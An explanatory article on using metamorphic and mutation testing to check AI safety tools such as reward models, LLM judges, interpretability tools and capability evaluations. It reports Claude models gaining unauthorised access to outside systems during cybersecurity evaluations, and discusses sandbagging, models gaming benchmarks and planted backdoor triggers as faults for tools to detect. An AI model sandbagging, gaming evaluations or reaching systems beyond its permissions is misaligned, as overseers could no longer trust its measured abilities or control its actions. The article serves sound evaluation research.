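# Metamorphic and mutation testing for validating AI safety tools

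## The problem of testing a tool when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing and mutation testing are two methods from software engineering. Metamorphic testing helps testers find errors in a program even when nobody knows its correct outputs. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by putting known faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch.

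Metamorphic and mutation testing matter to AI safety because the field relies on tools that assess AI systems but can be wrong themselves. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, an interpretability tool describes what happens inside a model, and a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Most of what these tools report can't be checked against a known correct answer.

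This gap was central to a dispute over evidence in 2026. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report*, dated August 2026, that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, as its three contributors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

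So METR accepted the result but doubted the tool that produced it. It had taken a similar position in May on an earlier Anthropic report about the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's agreement rested on other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model, so it depends partly on how well those evaluations work. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra sees this difficulty across the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good result on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the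 model to game it.

### Oracles

In software testing, an oracle is any source of the correct output for a given input, such as a table of known values or a person who works out the answer by hand. The term goes back to William Howden's work on program testing in the 1970s.

In 1982 Elaine Weyuker pointed out that testers often have no correct answer to check a program's output against, because people write many programs to find answers they cannot easily get any other way. She suggested writing a second program independently and comparing the two outputs. That doubles the work, and the two programs can share a mistake. The method works poorly for AI because two reward models trained on the same human ratings are likely to pick up the same quirks. Their agreement is then weak evidence that either is right.

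Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, define the oracle problem broadly, to include both cases where no oracle exists and cases where one exists but takes too many resources to use. For example, a panel of doctors could spend an afternoon deciding whether one long medical answer is right, but nobody can convene that panel for every answer a reward model scores during training.

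### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposed deriving new tests from the ones a program had already passed. Testers tended to think they had no further use for those tests. The method works even without an oracle.

The usual illustration is the sine function, for which

sin(π − x) = sin(x).

Suppose a tester has a routine that computes sines and no table to check it against. The routine returns 0.4794 for x = 0.5, and the tester cannot say whether that is right. The tester then runs it on π − 0.5, which is about 2.6416, and gets 0.4781. The two outputs should be equal, and the gap is far too large for rounding error. The routine therefore has a fault, and the tester has found it without ever knowing the sine of 0.5. (The test does not reveal which of the two outputs is wrong. Here it happens to be the second.)

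The original input, 0.5, is the source case, and the transformed input is the follow-up case. The rule connecting them is a metamorphic relation, which Segura, Sánchez and colleagues describe as having two parts, a transformation of the input and a relation that the outputs must then satisfy. The relation here is an invariance relation because it requires the same output. A directional relation requires the output to change in a stated direction, as when a larger x between 0 and π/2 must give a larger sine.

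Passing such a test proves less than failing it. A routine that returned twice the correct sine would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin(x), and so would one that returned 0 for every input. Both routines would fail a second test, which checks that the squares of sin(x) and sin(π/2 − x) sum to 1. But each relation can only rule out faults that violate it.

### Mutation testing

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described mutation testing in 1978 to address a different uncertainty. When a program passes all its tests, the program may be correct or the tests may be weak. To tell which, the tester puts faults in the program on purpose and runs the tests again.

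Take a three-line program that decides whether a parcel is too heavy for the ordinary rate:

```
def too_heavy(kilograms):
    limit = 20
    return kilograms > limit
```

A mutant is a copy of the program with one known fault. Here the tester changes `>` to `>=` in the last line, so the copy treats a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms as too heavy. The rule "replace `>` with `>=`" is a mutation operator, and the tester can apply it wherever `>` occurs in a longer program.

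Suppose the only tests are a 25-kilogram parcel and a 3-kilogram parcel. The original and the mutant both return yes for the first and no for the second, so the mutant survives. Its survival shows that the tests don't check the boundary. A test with a 20-kilogram parcel kills the mutant, because the original returns no and the mutant returns yes.

Over many mutants, the result is a mutation score:

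mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. If the post office records only whole kilograms, changing the last line to `kilograms >= 21` produces one. If 4 of 40 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 27 of the other 36, the score is 27 ÷ 36, or 75%.

The 1978 argument for testing with such small faults, as Cummings (2019) summarises it in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, rests on the coupling effect, a conjecture that tests which uncover simple errors will also uncover much more complex ones. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, add the premise that a competent programmer who understands the task but gets it wrong will still write something "close" to a correct program. This is a reasonable assumption about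 programmers, but it is much less obviously true of a neural network, which nobody wrote line by line.

### What the safety tools put out

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it on human comparisons, adjusting it until the answer that people preferred tends to get the higher score. In the most common set-up, the estimated chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

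P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Adding 3 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so an individual answer has no correct score for a tester to look up. Human comparisons are the nearest thing to an oracle, but raters disagree, and on a long proof or a large piece of code they may prefer the answer that merely looks better.

Interpretability tools describe what happens inside a model. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers then give each feature a label such as "legal language". To check the label against the truth, they would already have to know what the model computes at that point, which is what they built the tool to find out. They can't look it up in a design document, because the model's billions of internal numbers were set by training and no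 such document exists. Plausibility is not a reliable test either, because a wrong label can look as sensible as a right one.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are a less clear-cut case, because a single task often has a good oracle. An AI agent told to steal a file from a practice network either got the file or did not. The conclusion that evaluators draw from the tasks is harder to check. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it ran five tasks over 10 business days of access to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Nobody can look up the answer to that question. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that it was sandbagging (performing below its real ability). In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities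 than the company believes.

### Fitting the methods to the tools

In metamorphic testing, the safety tool is the program under test. The tester gives it a source case and a follow-up case and compares the outputs.

In mutation testing, the safety tool serves as the test suite, and whatever it inspects serves as the program. The tool may inspect an AI model's answer, a record of an AI agent's actions, or the model itself. Researchers make a mutant of a whole model by training it to have a known flaw. The result is a planted model, which much of the literature calls a "model organism". The planted flaw replaces the missing oracle because researchers who have successfully trained a hidden bad habit into a model know what a good tool should find, whereas nobody knows whether an ordinary model has such a habit.

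| Safety tool | A change that should leave the output alone | A fault the tool should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Different line breaks in an answer | A wrong drug dose in a correct answer |
| Interpretability tool | A layer's neurons in a new order, with the connections rearranged to match | A planted model that misbehaves when it meets a secret phrase |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | New file names in a hacking task | A planted model that sandbags |

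Metamorphic and mutation testing partly overlap. "A wrong dose must lower the score" is a directional relation, and the answer containing the wrong dose is a mutant, so a tester can describe the experiment as either kind of test.

An untested search can miss relevant records, as Anthropic learned in 2026. During some cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to search for affected transcripts, scanned roughly 141,000 of them and found three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in August, while assembling material to share with METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained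 a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four incidents again and no others as severe. This amounts to a tiny mutation test, with real faults in place of planted ones and a score of four out of four. It is some evidence that the scan works, but not much, because a scan that catches only 70% of incidents, each independently of the others, will still catch all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Several dozen planted incidents would have given a firmer figure, provided Anthropic put them in the right place. Planting them in the original 141,000 transcripts would have tested how well the scan read those transcripts, but the failure was in deciding which transcripts to collect.

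### Why one method is not enough

A scorer that gives every answer a 5 satisfies every invariance relation, because its score stays the same when someone changes the line breaks, rewords the greeting, or translates the whole answer into French. It also gives a 5 to an answer that contains a fatal dose. If a mutant counts as killed when it scores lower than the original, this scorer kills none, so its mutation score is 0%.

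A second scorer ignores the answer and draws a random number between 0 and 10. Each mutant has an even chance of scoring lower than its original, so the mutation score is about 50%. On a hard set of mutants, that could look like a real but mediocre ability to detect faults. The control cases, which are answers that the tester altered harmlessly or not at all, show that the scorer has no such ability, because it marks down half of them too. An invariance relation exposes it just as fast, because only 19% of pairs will pass even if the tester lets the two scores differ by up to a point.

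A little arithmetic shows what the two scorers have in common. Let d be the share of faulty cases that a tool flags and f the share of sound cases that it flags, which are its false alarms. When the tool flags nothing, the odds that a fault is present change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f).

For the constant scorer, d and f are both 0, and for the random scorer they are both 0.5. The multiplier is 1 in both cases, so a clean result from either scorer doesn't change the tester's estimate of the chance of a fault. A tool with d = 0.8 and f = 0.05 has a multiplier of about 0.21, so a clean result from it would lower an initial estimate of 20% to about 5%. In these terms, the doubt Jurkovic and colleagues raised about Anthropic's methods concerns d.

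A tool's d also varies from fault to fault. A scorer that only counts words will pass the test with the line breaks, kill every mutant that has lost a paragraph, and miss every mutant in which one digit of a dose has changed. Its mutation score could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which mutation operators the tester chose.

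## Writing metamorphic relations and checking that they hold

The relation sin(π − x) = sin(x) is a theorem, so any sine routine that breaks it has a fault. There is no such theorem for how a toxicity score should respond when somebody rewords a sentence, so a tester has to work out the relations for a safety tool from what the tool should measure. If the tester gets a relation wrong, a sound tool will look faulty.

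The work goes in this order:

1. Write down what the tool should measure and what kind of output it gives.
2. List the changes to an input that should leave the output alone, and the changes that should move it.
3. Turn each item on the list into a formula, with an allowance for noise.
4. Generate follow-up cases from realistic source cases.
5. Check that each follow-up case really is an instance of its relation.

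### What the tool should measure

Adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision. It should raise the score for coverage, provided the summary had left out something important and the new detail supplies it. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, use this example to show that one relation for "add detail" cannot serve both scorers. Formatting is similar. It should make no difference to a judge of faithfulness, which assesses whether a summary sticks to its source, but it may rightly affect a judge of professionalism. (The judges here are LLM judges, language models prompted to grade text.)

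Whether a metamorphic relation holds also depends on the form of the tool's output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should not change the sentiment label. This relation is right for a tool that can only answer positive, neutral or negative, but wrong for one that returns a number, because "excellent" is stronger praise. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) makes this point about a nearly identical pair, "great" and "superb".

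Testers can also derive relations from developers' own documents. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) draws tests from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the reports in which developers describe a model's behaviour and safety. Software extracted 178 candidate statements from the cards, and three researchers judged 56 of them to be safety claims. Outsiders could test only 29 of these by prompting the model, because most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that nobody outside the company could repeat. An existing benchmark of harmful requests had a relevant prompt for only 17 of the 29. The paper's method, LEST, tests the models themselves, but a tester could derive tests from a safety tool's published description in the same way.

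The wording of a claim also determines what would count against it. One claim was that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". Complying with a reworded harmful request is consistent with that claim, so the relation "a refusal must remain a refusal" does not test it. The researchers thought this relation was suitable for 11 claims, though they often disagreed about which ones.

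At least one of their matches looks doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one racial group but listed slurs against another when the request changed. Moshood and colleagues count this as contradicting the system card's statement that the model's behaviour "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The model was inconsistent, but Anthropic's statement describes only what happens when the model declines to answer questions in a particular bias benchmark.

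### From changes to formulas

Testers can reuse metamorphic relations from published work. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 distinct relations from them. Most are invariance relations, such as "adding spaces should not change the answer". Others require the answer to change, for example after someone inserts a negation, and a few specify the direction of the change.

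They write a relation as an implication, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ: whenever Rᵢ holds between the inputs, Rₒ must hold between the outputs. For a scorer s, a source case x and a follow-up case x′, an invariance relation might read

x′ is x with different line breaks ⇒ |s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the noise tolerance, the largest difference that the tester will put down to chance.

Ludwick and Hsiao give a directional example for a toxicity judge. The source case is a dry sentence about a neighbourhood sustainability programme. The follow-up case adds that a local association functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room" and should get its material in very large print, with pictures. The addition is insulting but contains no profanity. The relation is

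s(x′) ≥ s(x) − ε,

so the more toxic text must not get a clearly lower score.

This relation is weaker than it looks because a judge that only searches for swear words would miss the insult, give both texts the same score, and pass. To catch that judge, the tester must require s(x′) ≥ s(x) + δ, where δ is the smallest rise in score that would show the judge had detected the insult. But a large δ may fail a judge that reasonably scores the insult as mild. Zheng and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally, saying that weak relations miss failures while strong ones raise false alarms.

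Control cases help to set ε, as results from an open-source program for testing LLM judges illustrate. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents the program, which comes from RAND, a US research organisation, and has a fixed list of tests. One test rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict is reversed, and the judge should then change its decision. Others alter the layout, paraphrase the text, or change its length but not its content, and the score should stay the same. The program also submits identical copies to check whether a judge gives the same result each time, and writes new samples aimed at each level of a grading scale.

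Dev and colleagues tested four judges this way and reported that layout changes disrupted scoring more than paraphrasing did. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score in an average of 60% of paraphrased cases, against 35%, 52.5% and 40% in three layout tests. But they averaged only 37.5% on identical copies of the essays, so these figures are poor evidence that layout caused the errors. Each test also used only ten essays.

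When a tool returns text instead of a number, the tester needs a way to decide whether two outputs mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a small language model that rates the similarity of two texts. They treated ratings above 0.8 as "same" and, for relations that require a change, ratings below 0.4 as "different". These ratings can be wrong. In question answering, the model often rated "unknown" and a longer statement that the answer was not known as too dissimilar to count as the same answer.

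### Generating follow-up cases

Ordinary code can add spaces or swap letters, but testers usually prompt a language model to paraphrase. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a program that makes both kinds of change and then compares the tested model's outputs. In one example, a passage says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks what features glaciers form. The passage doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer to the original but answered "cirque" when the program added random spaces, and this difference reveals the fault.

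In their main study, Cho and colleagues applied 36 of the 191 relations to three language models on four tasks, running 561,267 tests. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation being tested, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

The data came with correct answers, which allowed a comparison with ordinary testing. In about 11% of tests, the model answered the source case correctly but violated the relation, a failure that checking that answer alone would have missed. In about 27%, the relation held even though the source answer was wrong, often because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs.

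### Where false alarms come from

The 18% rate of broken relations includes false alarms caused by the tests themselves. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand (elsewhere they give the number as 937) and judged 62% to be genuine faults. Multiplying 18% by 62% suggests that about 11% of the tests found a real fault, but this is a rough estimate because the sample took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how common such violations were. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

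The most common cause was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. Under one relation, a misspelling should not affect the answer, but the transformation turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which is so garbled that a different answer would not be a fault.

Errors in paraphrases are harder to notice. For example, a judge might score medical answers for safety, and the relation might require a paraphrase to get the same score as the source case. If the source case is "You may take up to four tablets a day" and a language model rewrites it as "Take four tablets a day", the upper limit becomes an instruction. The judge correctly gives the paraphrase a lower score because the advice is riskier, but the test records a violation because it assumes that the two sentences mean the same thing. The tester can't tell from the two scores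 that the paraphrase was at fault.

Repeating the test does not remove false alarms caused by bad transformations. Cho and colleagues reran every failing test until it had run ten times. Among the violations they had classified by hand, 21% of the genuine faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of these false alarms. The faulty follow-up text stays the same in every run, so the model keeps responding to it in the same way. A tester who kept only the most repeatable violations would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the genuine faults. The three models in the study (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) are old, but a bad follow-up case would still be bad with a better model, which might respond to the change in meaning more reliably.

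Transformations meant to preserve meaning can also change it in code, even though code is less ambiguous than English. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) implemented 39 transformations from earlier publications that were supposed to preserve a program's behaviour. A manual check showed that 23 of them changed it.

Sometimes the relation itself is false in a corner case. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a relation that a language model wrote for software that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The relation was that spaces at the end of a file should make no difference. This is usually true, but trailing spaces can count as content in blocks of text marked a certain way, so correct software failed the test. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repair the relation,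 it mostly fixed cases that resembled the examples they had supplied.

### Checking each case

SANE, which Ludwick and Hsiao published in October 2026, automates most of the procedure for LLM judges. It starts from six requirements that any scorer should meet: monotonicity, subadditivity, repeatability, robustness, dynamic range and calibration. In their usual senses, these mean that:

- more of the measured quality should not lower the score;
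- a combined text should not score more than the sum of its parts;
- the same input should get the same score;
- irrelevant changes should have no effect;
- scores should spread over the available scale;
- a score should match the true degree of the quality.

An AI agent reads the judge's specification, its code and some typical inputs. It works out what this judge must be able to do, such as recognising an insult that contains no profanity. From that it writes "recipes", each with a change and the relation that should hold after it, and generates cases for each recipe.

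A case is valid only if it meets three conditions:

- **A:** the recipe fits what the scorer should measure. A recipe that expects added detail to lower a coverage score fails here.
- **Z:** the text realises the change. This fails if the agent had to add an insult and wrote something polite.
- **I:** the relation applies to this particular case. A new detail cannot raise the coverage score of a summary that already covered everything.

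The probability that a generated case is valid is then

Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z).

Losses can add up even when no single step looks bad. In an invented example, 90% of 1,000 generated cases come from fitting recipes, which leaves 900. If 80% of those realise the change, 720 remain, and if the relation applies to 95% of these, 684 are valid. So Pr(J) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The tester mainly cares about the violations, and valid cases can make up a much smaller share of these than of all the cases. Suppose, again for illustration, that the judge breaks the relation in 5% of the valid cases and 30% of the invalid ones. There would be about 34 violations from the 684 valid cases and 95 from the other 316, so roughly a quarter of the reported faults would be real.

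Moshood and colleagues found a severe case of this effect. They rewrote 97 harmful requests into 1,836 variants, using synonyms, paraphrases and other changes meant to preserve the harmful intent. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% preserved it. Automatic classifiers then flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to refuse the original request but comply with the variant. In only 28% of these cases did the variant clearly keep the original intent. A model should answer a request that has become harmless, so bad rewrites were overrepresented among the apparent failures. The classifiers also mislabeled many responses as compliant. Human checking confirmed 19 of the 312 cases as genuine failures, which still contradicted six of the nine claims that the refusal test could address with the available prompts.

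### How well SANE's checks work

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both programs used Claude Opus 5 to generate cases from the same 1,200 source examples, with no human review. GPT-5.2 gave three separate verdicts on each of the three conditions, and the majority decided. A recipe and its valid cases counted as a validated test family if at least six of ten sampled cases passed.

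| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct recipes that fit a scorer | 108 | 7 |
| Pr(A) | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Pr(Z given A) | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Pr(I given A and Z) | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Pr(J) | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Rank correlation with human-labelled results | 0.852 | 0.100 |

SANE's advantage is in quantity, and its cases are slightly less likely to be valid than the Harness's. The gap between 108 and 7 also overstates the practical difference, because the Harness applies its seven recipes to every judge, which gave 25 pairs in which the recipe suited the judge. Under the strictest rule, which required all ten sampled cases to be valid, SANE had 22 families and the Harness had 14. Eight of SANE's families found faults, compared with seven of the Harness's. Under the ordinary rule, however, SANE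 found faults in all five judges, while the Harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

The rank correlations matter more, because they show whether models that pass the tests more often are also better judges. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, then by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a set of human-labelled examples. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. SANE's 0.852 is strong evidence that its tests measured something relevant, at least for faithfulness, the only quality for which Ludwick and Hsiao made this comparison. The Harness's 0.100 is harder to interpret, because the Harness had only 55 valid cases against SANE's 165, which made its pass rates noisier, and because models of very different quality had similarly high pass rates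 on it.

The main weakness is that a language model determined which tests of language models were valid, and no person checked its verdicts. Taking the majority of three GPT-5.2 verdicts can correct an occasional error, but not one that GPT-5.2 makes every time. The figure of 0.987 could therefore mean that the relations nearly always applied, or that GPT-5.2 seldom detected when they did not. The three conditions also don't cover whether a relation is strict enough to find the fault it targets. The toxicity example passed all three unanimously, even though a judge that failed to detect the insult would satisfy the relation.

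Simpler filters exist. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, test whether a source text x and its rewrite x′ each follow from the other, using a model that estimates the probability of entailment:

M(x, x′) = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)).

The filter accepts a rewrite only if M exceeds a threshold. It checks entailment in both directions because "Take two tablets with food" entails "Take two tablets", even though the second sentence omits a condition. A further check rejects rewrites that a language model scores as much less natural than the original, since clumsy grammar alone could change the output of the tool under test.

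Human annotators mostly agreed that the rewrites the filter accepted had kept their label. But in one illustration, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", for which M is 0.65. This rewrite is clearly invalid for testing whether a sentiment classifier's output stays the same, and the filter would reject it only if the threshold were above 0.65.

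Human review remains the better check, and some kinds of material need it more than others. Dev and colleagues accepted the Harness's rewrites of single answers and essays without edits. But when a language model altered records of AI agents' actions to introduce violations, reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records, mainly because the model's safety guardrails had interfered.

Reviewers with limited time should read the violations first, because invalid cases are concentrated there. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) advises teams to begin with five to ten relations specific to their own system, few enough for someone to examine each one before generating thousands of cases from it.

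## Making mutants and deciding which ones count

Mutants need checking, just as follow-up cases do. A planted fault may break a program so badly that any test would catch it, have no effect, or change something the tester meant to leave alone. Counting such mutants makes the mutation score misleading, so the tester has to decide where to plant faults and which mutants to count.

### Where to put the fault

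| Place | Example | Cost of one mutant | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or training code | Examples that teach a model a bad habit | At least one training run | Interpretability tools, searches for hidden behaviour, capability evaluations |
| Finished weights | One neuron's outgoing connections set to zero | A quick edit | Whether a set of test questions detects damage |
| Surrounding software | A log that omits failed commands | An edit and a rerun | Monitors, graders, the evaluation's own safeguards |
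| Output | A wrong dose in a correct answer | An edit, and a check that the result is wrong | Reward models, LLM judges, harm classifiers |

Training gives the most control over how the mutant behaves and is the usual way to make a planted model, but it also takes the most computing time. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes when the software edited finished weights, and more than 123 hours when it retrained the network for each mutant. With large language models, researchers usually avoid training from scratch by giving an existing model some extra training.

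Weight edits take little compute, but they are crude. Adding random noise to the weights will make a model worse at many things, but it is very unlikely to produce a model that is honest about everything except its own training. Such edits can show whether a set of test questions detects damage, but they are a poor way to test a search for deception.

Evaluators can plant faults in the surrounding software without any training. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes altering the messages that pass between the parts of a self-driving car. For example, a mutant could delete an obstacle from the data that the perception module sends to the planning module, but only between the second and third seconds of a simulated drive. The paper doesn't test the proposal with an experiment. The open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations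 was a real fault in the surrounding software. Evaluators could plant a harmless version, such as a connection to a dummy server that the model should be unable to reach, and see whether their checks detect it.

Altering an output takes the least effort and doesn't require access to the model that produced it. But an altered output can't test an interpretability tool, because the change doesn't affect the model's internal activity.

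### Mutating a neural network

Mutation operators such as changing `>` to `>=` work on a program whose behaviour is written in its code. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data and weights, so researchers needed different operators. Two groups published some in 2018.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed eight operators that act before training and eight that act on the finished network. The first eight duplicate, mislabel, delete, shuffle or add noise to training data, or they add a layer, remove a layer, or remove a layer's activation function (the step that lets a layer compute more than a weighted sum). The other eight include:

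- replacing a weight w with a random value from a normal distribution centred on w;
- shuffling the weights of a neuron's incoming connections;
- setting a neuron's outgoing connections to zero;
- reversing the sign of a neuron's output before its activation function;
- deactivating a whole layer.

The ordinary mutation score was of little use here. Given thousands of test images, a mutant will almost always get at least one wrong that the original got right, so nearly every mutant dies. Ma and colleagues therefore counted classes, such as the ten digits. A test set kills a class of a mutant if it includes an image of that class that the original classifies correctly and the mutant does not. The score is

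mutation score = total classes killed, over all mutants ÷ (number of mutants × number of classes).

If a digit reader has five mutants and the tests kill 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 of their ten classes, the score is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Ma and colleagues also discarded any mutant that got more than 20% of the test images wrong, because it differed too much from the original.

They checked the score by comparing balanced test sets with test sets drawn mainly from one class, and the balanced sets scored higher every time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a score that counts classes is bound to be higher for a test set that covers all of them.

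The other group, Shen and colleagues, presented MuNN, whose five operators change weights, change biases (constants that a neuron adds to its input), delete input neurons, delete hidden neurons, or change an activation function. They measured how much accuracy each mutant lost on handwritten digits but gave no rule for how large a loss counts as a kill. This is a serious gap because retraining the unaltered network also shifts its accuracy.

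Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, supplied the missing rule, a statistical comparison over repeated runs. They tried operators from both projects at many strengths, making 23,760 mutants of five systems. Of the 20 operators they analysed, 17 produced useful mutants. The other three, which shuffled training data, duplicated it or changed biases, never produced a mutant that the tests could kill.

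Mutation strength mattered as much as the choice of operator. For one digit classifier, removing training data made no detectable difference until at least 25% was gone, and at 99% even the weakest test set detected the change. Shuffling weights had a much narrower useful range, with mutants becoming killable when the operator affected 5% of neurons and trivial at 10%, the next strength tested. On image classifiers for a harder dataset, the corresponding figures were 0.1% and 0.5%, so a strength that works for one network can be useless for another.

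*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) bases its mutation operators on real developer mistakes, drawn from three earlier studies of faults in deep-learning systems. It leaves out faults that crash the program, because any test would reveal them. It defines 35 operators and implements 24. Some operators damage the training data, for example by making a rare class even rarer. Others set the learning rate too low, use the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce), or make too few passes through the data.

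DeepCrime also searches for a suitable mutation strength. To find how much training data to delete, it first tries the most extreme setting, 99%. If the resulting mutant is killable, it tries the middle of the range, about 50%, then keeps halving the range around the boundary between killable and unkillable mutants until the range is small enough. This binary search finds a fault that is only just detectable. It is slow because, by default, DeepCrime trains both the original and the mutant 20 times before deciding whether a test set has killed the mutant.

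Its mutation score leaves out faults that nothing has been able to detect. Humbatova and colleagues use the training data as the reference, since a network should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from. Suppose the training data can reveal any deletion from 5% to 99%, while the test set reveals only those from 25% to 99%. The test set's score for this operator is then

(99 − 25) ÷ (99 − 5) = 74 ÷ 94 ≈ 79%.

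Later work has mostly tried to make mutants more stable or reduce the computation needed to create them. DeepMutation++ added operators for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and MuFF added a check that mutants behave consistently from run to run. TensorMutation, published in November 2026, tries to reproduce the effect of retraining with less computation. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network on 19,161 pairs of originals and DeepCrime mutants. Given a new network and a fault, it predicts how retraining with that fault would have changed the new network's weights.

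The predictions are still rough. On nine programs that the predictor had not seen, Ahmed and colleagues compared the inputs that killed each predicted mutant with those that killed its retrained counterpart. The median overlap was 0.232 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.126 for random weight changes of the same size. The predictions beat the random changes on only five of the nine programs. The method has been tried only on simple classifiers with fewer than a million connections, so anyone who needs a planted language model still has to train it.

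*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) used DeepCrime's mutants, along with real faults, to test programs that look for mistakes in the design or training of a network. The best of the existing programs found an average of 31% of the faults when only the known repair counted, and 61% when the researchers also accepted alternative repairs that worked at least as well. An interpretability tool could also score too low if it described a planted flaw correctly but in terms that the answer key doesn't contain.

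### Equivalent mutants

A surviving mutant may show that a test is weak, or it may be equivalent to the original. No general procedure can always tell these apart. To see why, take any program Q and put it inside a slightly larger one:

```
def original():
    run(Q)
    return 0
```

A program runs another program, Q, and then returns 0. A mutation operator changes the 0 to a 1. If Q eventually stops, the original returns 0 and the mutant returns 1, so they differ. If Q runs forever, neither returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A procedure that could identify every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

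The proof doesn't rule out settling particular cases, and many are easy. A safety tool that accepts text up to a fixed length has a finite number of possible inputs. If its output involves no randomness, a tester could in theory try them all, but in practice there are far too many.

Equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software projects, according to estimates cited by Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*. Suppose that 78 of 200 mutants (39%) are equivalent and that a test suite kills 110 of the other 122. Its correct mutation score is 90%, but a tester who leaves the equivalent mutants in will report 55%. The opposite mistake, removing all 90 survivors on the assumption that they are equivalent, is worse for safety because it raises the score to 100% and hides the 12 faults that the tests missed.

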